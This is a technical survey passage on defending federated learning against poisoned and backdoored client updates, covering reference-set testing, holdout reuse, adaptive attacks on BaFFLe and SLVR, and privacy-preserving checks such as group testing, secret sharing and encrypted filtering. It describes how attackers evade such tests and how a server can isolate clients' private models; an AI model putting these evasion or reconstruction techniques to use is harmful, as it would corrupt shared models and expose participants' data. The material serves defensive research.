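Prediction entropy already has a limited range. With ten classes, the guarantee puts a model's true average entropy within 0.08 of the measured value in the direction being tested. But this is of little use against an attacker who rescales the model's outputs, because rescaling changes the entropy on all images, including the secret ones. Keeping the images secret protects a test only against attacks that must treat those images differently from the rest to pass.

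Finally, the guarantee covers only the kind of data in the reference set. If the server tests models on generated paintings of frogs, the results show how well the models classify such paintings. The formula does not account for the difference between these paintings and the photographs that clients will classify.

### How known or reused images weaken the guarantee

If the attacker knows the images, it can choose a model that does well on them and badly on others, so the model is no longer independent of the test. The server could apply the formula for many models to every model the attacker could choose, but there are too many for the result to be useful. FedGuard's MNIST network has 421,642 parameters. If each is stored in 32 bits, the formula gives a margin of about 6,200 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

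Reusing secret images causes the same problem more slowly, because each decision to accept or reject a model reveals a little about the reference set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes the equivalent problem for data analysts, who can easily overfit to a test set, even if they aren't trying to cheat, by choosing each new analysis after seeing earlier results.

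One way to limit the damage is to count how many different sequences of decisions the server could have made. After $k$ decisions, each yes or no, there are at most $2^k$ possible sequences. If the attacker chooses its model using only those decisions and information unrelated to the reference images, it has at most $2^k$ possible choices. The margin is then

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2n}}$$

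The same paper makes a similar argument based on how long a description must be to record past results. The table gives the margins for one model and 1,200 reference images.

| Earlier decisions that could affect the model | Margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 6.4 points |
| 100 | 17.4 points |
| 1,000 | 53.9 points |

The server's decisions about honest clients count too, because they affect the merged model that the attacker receives. With 30 clients, the server makes 120 decisions in four rounds and more than 1,000 in 34. Each round's models depend on the server's decisions in previous rounds, so the earlier margin of 6.8 points for 3,000 models doesn't apply to ordinary federated training with a reused reference set, even if the server keeps the images secret.

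These margins are upper limits on the damage. A real attacker may find it hard to learn anything useful from most decisions, particularly if it can't tell which clients the server accepted. But a server that adjusts clients' weights continuously can reveal more than a yes-or-no decision would. The formula doesn't apply to continuous loss weights, such as Sageflow's, unless the server rounds them to a limited number of values.

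Statisticians have found ways to reuse test data more safely by releasing only limited or noisy results. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes a method that needs data in proportion to the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions require about twice as much data. Under the counting argument, the reference set would have to be almost four times as large to keep the same margin. Square-root growth is close to the best possible for any computationally efficient method that can answer arbitrary questions of this type.

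The 2015 method, called the reusable holdout, compares an analyst's result on other data with the result on the secret test set, and reveals a noisy version of the secret result only if the two differ a lot. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses this method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the test set. This limit could matter more in federated learning, because a malicious client could deliberately submit bad hypotheses to reach it, whereas an analyst produces them by accident.

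Sageflow, FedGuard, SD-CSFL and BaFFLe don't add noise to their scores in this way.

### Experiments with attackers who know the rule

Andreina and colleagues gave their adaptive attacker BaFFLe's rule and its settings, including the number of past models it uses and the number of votes needed to reject a new one, but not the data that the server or honest clients would use for testing. Even without that data, the attacker got a third of the poisoned models past a server testing alone in two of the three data splits. The server held the most data in one of these splits and the least in the other, which suggests that there were too few attacks for precise rates. Ten clients voting without the server missed 11% in one split and none in the other two.

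Letting clients vote adds a risk that testing on server-held data doesn't, because malicious clients can vote too. Andreina and colleagues found that, in the worst case, only about half of the honest testers recognised an adaptive attack. Assuming this worst case, they calculate that the vote can tolerate at most three malicious testers out of ten. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, random selection would exceed that limit in about one round in nine, the same rate as for Krum.

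Choi and colleagues tested SLVR against attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. SLVR checks each client's model on labelled images from a group of other clients, scoring it by its gain in accuracy over the previous merged model. For each model, SLVR drops the highest and lowest scores from the group and averages the rest, then removes the clients with the worst averages. It also rejects updates that are much larger than the median.

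They compared this with four rules that check the size or direction of updates. For each defence, an attacker that knew the rule searched for the most damaging updates that would still pass. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and the Dirichlet parameter was 0.5. The table shows accuracy after 500 rounds under these adaptive attacks.

| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
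| Size limit based on clients' updates | 88.3% | 70.9% | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| Size limit based on public data | 45.4% | 58.3% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| Distance from an update trained on public data | 96.5% | 79.8% | 30.8% | 29.1% |
| Direction of the update | 86.3% | 71.4% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| SLVR | 97.4% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 73.3% |

Ordinary attacks would not have revealed these differences. Under random noise, flipped labels and reversed signs, all five defences had CIFAR-10 accuracies between 77.0% and 79.9%. Under adaptive attacks, SLVR's accuracy fell about four points below its lowest score on the ordinary attacks, while the other four defences fell 48 to 66 points below theirs. Most defences that rely on reference data have been tested with standard attacks, and those tests may likewise have missed large differences between them.

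The comparison doesn't show whether private data made the difference. The four other rules don't run clients' models on labelled images. Three of them use 10,000 public images, but only to set their limits. SLVR's advantage might come mostly from measuring accuracy, which a server with its own labelled images could also do. Running the same accuracy test once with public images and once with private images would separate the two explanations.

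Choi and colleagues also considered malicious clients that supply bad test data. They let these clients set their scores directly rather than through test data, with malicious models getting the highest possible score and honest models the lowest. They prove that no manipulation of the test images could help an attacker more. SLVR's results in the table therefore include a stronger version of this attack than a real client could probably carry out.

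With ten malicious clients, each group of checkers has 21 members, so honest clients always have a majority. The server drops the five highest and five lowest scores and averages the rest. If ten of the 21 checkers were malicious, five of their scores would remain in the average, so an honest majority isn't enough. But a random group has about two malicious members on average, and fewer than 1% of groups have six or more. SLVR's protection therefore depends on choosing the checkers at random and on malicious clients being a small minority.

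In a longer experiment in which 20% of clients were malicious, SLVR's accuracy after 1,000 rounds was 97% on MNIST, 87% on Fashion-MNIST, 83% on SVHN and 72% on CIFAR-10. These attacks aimed to raise the merged model's overall loss, so the results don't show whether SLVR can stop a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged.

### Using fresh data

The simplest way to stop attackers from learning about the reference images is to use each one only once. If the server draws new images after the clients have submitted their models, as Zeno does, those models can't depend on the images. The sampling guarantee then holds even if the attacker knows everything about earlier rounds. With 30 models and 1,200 new images, the margin for one round is 5.2 points.

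Testing on 1,200 new labelled images every round would take 120,000 images over a 100-round training run, twice as many as CIFAR-10 contains. The server could instead draw 1,200 at random each round from a fixed collection of 12,000. This makes the next test harder to predict, but the server reuses images over many rounds, so the attacker can gradually learn about the whole collection.

Generated data are easier to replace. *Robust Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* describes a server that generates its own test data and needs no outside dataset. Such a server could make a new set for every round. The guarantee would then apply to the generator's images, so its usefulness would depend on how realistic they are. An attacker with access to a similar generator could also practise on similar images.

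SLVR also refreshes its test data, which clients supply from their private data every round, so the test changes as their data does. Choi and colleagues tried this with 100 clients that began with MNIST digits. Every 100 or 250 rounds, either 20 of them switched to SVHN's house numbers or 20 new clients joined with SVHN data. Two of the other defences, whose limits came from a fixed set of MNIST images, rejected every update from the SVHN clients. SLVR accepted enough of them for the merged model to keep improving on both kinds of digit.

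This experiment ran without SLVR's limit on update size, which was part of its defence against adaptive attacks. A limit based on the median update tended to exclude SVHN clients because their updates were larger. The results therefore don't establish that one set of rules can both withstand an adaptive attacker and accept honest clients with new kinds of data.

### Hiding decisions and combining tests

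A server can also try to hide which clients it rejected, as SD-CSFL does by sending them a slightly altered model. This would be less effective against an attacker with several clients, who could compare their copies and notice a difference, since all accepted clients receive the same model. Sending everyone the same model avoids that problem, but an attacker can still look for the effects of its update in that model.

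Combining tests is more promising because an attacker must pass them all with one model. Rescaling outputs can give a model normal entropy, but it doesn't correct the model's errors. Keeping a model accurate on ordinary images can hide a backdoor from a loss test, but a limit on the size of updates still prevents the attacker from inserting the backdoor all at once. In DeepSight's experiments, an attacker evaded the comparison of outputs but not the other measurements.

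*Hammer and Anvil* argues more generally for combining defences, because different types of defence work against different types of backdoor attack. It proposes a combined defence and tests it against its attacker with full information. Choi and colleagues give a similar reason for using two checks in SLVR. Accuracy can be an unreliable sign of an attack early in training, so SLVR relies more on the size limit at that stage. The accuracy check becomes more useful as the model stabilises.

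Each extra test can also reject more honest clients. If three independent tests each wrongly reject 5% of them, together they reject 14%. Clients with unusual data may fail several tests for the same reason. The total is then lower, but the tests keep rejecting the same clients.

Even when a combination of defenses can't detect a backdoor, it can make the attack harder. If a size limit or a loss test makes scaling impractical, an attacker may need many more clients to get the same result. In the word-prediction task of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker would have needed 50 times as many.

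## Testing models the server is not allowed to see

The server needs a client's model to test it on reference data, but that model can reveal the data it was trained on. The server can reconstruct that data by inventing training examples, computing the update they would produce, and adjusting the examples until the result matches the client's real update. Choi and colleagues give such reconstruction attacks as the reason for combining federated learning with secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates.

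### How secure aggregation blocks the tests

In the most common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 2 and 4, and the pairs agree on 10, 7 and 3. The clients send 5 + 10 + 7 = 22, 2 − 10 + 3 = −5 and 4 − 7 − 3 = −6. The random numbers cancel in the sum, so the server gets the correct total of 11 without learning any client's value. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) credits Google with the first practical protocol, which still works when some clients drop out.

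The server needs only the sum of the clients' models for averaging, but it can't compute each model's loss or entropy from that sum. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) listed defence under secure aggregation as an open problem. One partial solution is a range proof, which lets a client prove that its update is within a size limit without revealing the update. This restricts attacks that rely on scaled-up updates, but it doesn't test what the model predicts.

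The server also can't ask for the sum of the updates with and without one client, as the error-impact test of Fang and colleagues requires, because subtracting one sum from the other would give it that client's update. BaFFLe avoids this problem by testing only merged models, but a failed test doesn't show which client caused the failure.

According to *The Federation Strikes Back*, secure aggregation's guarantee covers only a single round and doesn't extend to attacks that combine several rounds. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes an attack in which the server breaks the protocol by sending the correct model to one target client and altered models to the rest. The altered models suppress the other clients' gradients, so the sum contains only the target's gradient.

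### Testing overlapping groups

A compromise is to let the server see sums over small groups. Suppose four clients form a grid:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | A | B |
| **Row 2** | C | D |

The server gets one summed model for each row and column and runs all four on its reference set. If only A is malicious, row 1 and column 1 fail, which identifies A. If A and D are both malicious, every row and column fails. The same happens if B and C are malicious, or any three clients are, so the server can't tell which clients are malicious.

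The server can calculate the probability that each client is malicious. Suppose one client in ten is malicious and each test is wrong 5% of the time. If only row 1 and column 1 fail, there is a 97% probability that client A, which is in both groups, is malicious. If all four groups fail, the probability is 53% for every client.

This method, called group testing, is the basis of a defence by Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *FedGT*. It is meant for up to about 50 institutions, such as hospitals or banks. In the main experiments, the server tested 15 clients once, early in training:

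1. It put the clients into eight overlapping groups of four, using a pattern from an error-correcting code, and got one summed model per group by secure aggregation.
2. It measured each group model's accuracy on 100 labelled images. For attacks on a single class, it measured how often the model recognised that class.
3. It clustered the groups by this result and by a one-number summary of the model's last layer. It passed the best-scoring cluster and failed all the others.
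4. It calculated how likely each client was to be malicious, assuming that each test had a 5% chance of being wrong.
5. It removed the suspects and continued training with the remaining clients under secure aggregation.

A weakness of step 3 is that the server always passes some groups. If A and D in the grid are malicious, each group contains exactly one attacker, so the four group models would probably score alike and form a single cluster, which the server would pass. The server could avoid this by comparing the groups with a fixed standard, such as the accuracy of the previous merged model.

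### What the group sums reveal

The server can add and subtract group sums to try to isolate a client. Let $G$ be a table with a 1 wherever a client belongs to a group and a 0 elsewhere, and let $b$ be the multiples of the group sums that the server combines. The privacy level is the smallest number of clients that any such combination can involve:

$$r = \min_{bG \neq 0} \lVert bG \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the entries that aren't zero. In the grid, $r = 2$. Subtracting column 1 from row 1 leaves B − C, but no combination isolates one client. In the experiments with 15 clients, $r = 4$, so Xhemrishi and colleagues equate the privacy with that of secure aggregation among four clients. The protection is weaker if clients collude with the server, since three members of a group could expose the fourth by revealing their own models.

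The privacy proof covers only the group sums. Suppose the server removes A from the grid and then asks for the sum of the same models from B, C and D. It already knows C + D, so it can subtract that to get B's model. It can also subtract B + D to get C's model, and then work out D's. The remaining clients should therefore train again before the server adds up their models.

### How well group testing finds attackers

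When five of the 15 clients relabelled horses as deer, the undefended CIFAR-10 model classified nearly 40% of horses as deer. Xhemrishi and colleagues tested two versions of FedGT. One estimates the number of malicious clients and removes that many, which lowered the error rate to 18.32%. The other removes every client whose score crosses a threshold, which lowered it to 5.32%. A geometric median computed under secure aggregation, which doesn't identify malicious clients, lowered it to 25.16%.

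The server is much less reliable at identifying individual clients. Eight pass-or-fail results can form only 256 patterns, but there are 455 ways to choose three attackers from 15 clients, so no method of interpreting the results can always find all three. The paper's error score averages missed attackers and wrongly removed clients, each as a share of all clients, so doubling it gives the share of clients that the server misclassified. That share was 12–18% (about two or three of 15 clients) for the version that estimates the number of attackers and 17–40% (about three to six) for the threshold version.

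A server that removed nobody would misclassify only the attackers, an average of 2.5 or 3 clients in these experiments. FedGT is still useful because missing an attacker can do much more harm than removing a few honest clients.

That is less true when clients' data differ. In tests on photographs of skin lesions, split by imaging equipment, FedGT sometimes outperformed a server that knew which clients were malicious. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that FedGT also removed honest clients whose unusual data made the merged model worse. Hospitals in a real system might object, since the model may most need training data from those clients' patients.

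Group testing adds little overhead. The test round needs about twice the communication of an ordinary secure-aggregation round, and the server runs only eight models on 100 images. But the number of possible states in the step 4 calculation grows exponentially with the number of groups, from 256 for eight groups to 4,096 for the 12 groups used with 30 clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues consider the calculation impractical for thousands of devices. Testing only once also misses clients that turn malicious later, though the researchers consider that scenario unrealistic for large institutions.

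### Testing models in secret shares

SLVR, the defence of Choi and colleagues, tests each model individually without showing it to the server. It uses secure multi-party computation, in which several computers, called nodes, compute together on data that none of them can read. Each client splits every number in its model into random shares and sends each share to a different node. For example, in arithmetic that keeps only the last digit, a client could split 7 into 4, 9 and 4, which add up to 17. The nodes can add two secret numbers by each adding the shares they hold, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them.

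The clients also send shares of a few private test images. In each round, the nodes use the shares to run SLVR's two checks, which measure each model's gain in accuracy on other clients' images and the size of its update. The nodes give each client a hidden verdict $b_i$, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and compute shares of $\sum_i b_i w_i$. They then combine these shares to reveal the merged model.

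The server learns only the merged model, not the scores or the verdicts, but the clients must trust that a majority of the nodes are honest. In the three-node system that Choi and colleagues timed, this means that no two nodes may collude. Two colluding nodes could read the clients' models and private images. The nodes could be separate servers or a committee of clients.

The server does not need a public reference set, though the protocol would presumably also work with one. The server could secret-share its own labelled images with the nodes, which would keep the images hidden from clients and the models hidden from the server.

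In Choi and colleagues' tests, SLVR performed well against adaptive attackers as measured by the merged model's accuracy, but that measure doesn't show how often the nodes judged a client correctly. The nodes keep a fixed share of clients, so when ten of 100 clients are assumed to be attackers, the nodes reject at least ten even if nobody attacks.

The main drawback is running time. Choi and colleagues simulated the three nodes on one laptop, with ten test images from each checking client. The table gives the running times for 20 clients over a fast local network and a slower long-distance one. LeNet-5 is a small neural network for recognising digits, and ResNet-18 is a much larger one for photographs.

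| Step | LeNet-5, local | LeNet-5, long-distance | ResNet-18, local | ResNet-18, long-distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | 1.8 s | 8.9 s | 6.2 min | 13.6 min |
| Accuracy check | 20.2 s | 2.9 min | 7.2 min | 57.9 min |
| Selecting the best | 2.7 s | 23.5 s | 2.7 s | 23.5 s |

The times reported for the accuracy check seem to cover only one client's model. The paper's description of the benchmark mentions only enough checking clients for one model. Going from ten clients to 20 raises the number of checking clients from three to five, and the data sent for LeNet-5 rises by almost the same ratio. If the times do cover one model, checking all 20 ResNet-18 models one after another would take more than two hours on the local network and 19 hours on the slower one. Choi and colleagues point out that the nodes could run many of these checks in parallel. A version that uses the models'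 probabilities instead of their accuracy takes about half as long.

The robustness experiments used 100 clients, each checked by 21 others, so a full round would take far more work than any set-up in the benchmark. When the models are unencrypted, the server needs so little computation for such tests that it can repeat them every round.

### Filtering encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result. *Robust Federated Learning via Byzantine Filtering over Encrypted Updates* (Bendoukha, Boudguiga and colleagues, 2026) uses it to filter out malicious clients. The filter examines only one layer's parameters and never runs the model on an input, so it isn't a reference-set test, although the server does need public or synthetic data to prepare it.

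Before federated training starts, the server trains imitation models on its reference data, produces an honest and a malicious update at each stage, and trains a support vector machine to tell them apart. FedGuard prepares its classifier similarly but applies it to predictions rather than updates. Bendoukha and colleagues keep the encrypted calculation manageable by choosing the layer that best reveals the attack and compressing its changes to 8 or 64 numbers.

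In each round, the server computes an encrypted weight $P_j$ between 0 and 1 for each client. If $n_j$ is the client's number of examples, the merged model is

$$w = \frac{1}{S}\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}P_j w_j, \qquad S = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}P_j$$

The clients decrypt it together. Each holds part of the key, and decryption takes more parts than the colluding clients are assumed to hold. The server sees neither the individual models nor the weights. It must follow the protocol, but it may try to learn what it can and collude with some of the clients.

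The encryption scheme can't divide, so the server approximates $1/S$ with a method that starts from $x_0 = 4 - 4S$ and computes $x_{k+1} = x_k(2 - Sx_k)$ twice. This multiplies the correct merged model by

$$1-(1-2S)^8$$

The result is exact at $S = 0.5$, which is about what an accurate filter would produce in the experiments, where half of the clients were malicious. At $S = 0.95$, the printed formula shrinks the merged model to 57% of its proper size, and at $S = 1$, when the filter fully accepts every client, the formula sets every parameter to zero. Anyone implementing the method for a system with few attackers would need a different starting value.

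The paper's abstract reports accuracies of 90% to 94% in identifying malicious updates. The detailed results are F1 scores, and the lowest is slightly below that range:

| Attack | Dataset | F1 | Time to filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Traffic signs | 90.3% | 6.8 s |
| Flipped labels | Income records | 91.5% | 24.4 s |
| Reversed gradients | CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 6.4 s |
| Shuffled labels | FEMNIST | 89.2% | 7.1 s |

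If honest and malicious updates are equally common and the filter is equally likely to misclassify either, an F1 of 90% means it misclassifies one update in ten. The main experiments tested each filter on the type of attack it was trained to recognise, so these scores don't show how well it would recognise other types.

With five of ten clients malicious, the filter cut the success rate of the traffic-sign backdoor from nearly 100% to below 25%. The attackers had put the trigger in 90% of their training images, which probably made their updates easier to recognise. With shuffled labels, accuracy remained about ten points lower than in training without an attack.

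The times come from a laptop-class processor. Filtering and aggregation together take 8.3 to 26.1 seconds, only slightly longer than filtering alone, so the totals seem to cover either one client's model or several filtered in parallel. The paper's introduction gives 3 to 7 seconds for an aggregation, which conflicts with its detailed results. The server also takes 23 to 33 seconds per round to refresh the encrypted model so that it can keep computing on it, but it can do this while the clients train.

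### Privacy, precision and cost

| | Group testing | SLVR | Encrypted filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the server sees | Sums of four or six models, and which groups fail | The merged model | Encrypted models only |
| Who must be trusted | A server that follows the protocol, and clients that don't help it | A majority of the nodes | A server that follows the protocol, and enough clients to protect the key |
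| What is tested | Predictions of group models | Predictions of each model | Parameters of one layer |
| Precision | Two to six of 15 clients misclassified | Measured by the merged model's accuracy | F1 of 89–94% |
| Extra cost | One round with about twice the communication | Seconds to an hour to check accuracy, apparently for one model | 6–24 seconds of filtering |

The precision figures aren't directly comparable, because the attacks and the share of malicious clients differ. Group testing suits a small number of institutions that have similar data and accept some loss of privacy. SLVR is closest to ordinary reference-set testing because it scores each model's predictions separately. However, it's practical only for small networks or for operators with a lot of computing power. The encrypted filter is faster but doesn't test predictions.

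Because SLVR and the encrypted filter hide the verdicts, the server can't ban a client that attacks repeatedly or tell an honest hospital that its model keeps being rejected because of its data. Group testing lets the server do both, though with 15 clients it will often identify the wrong one.
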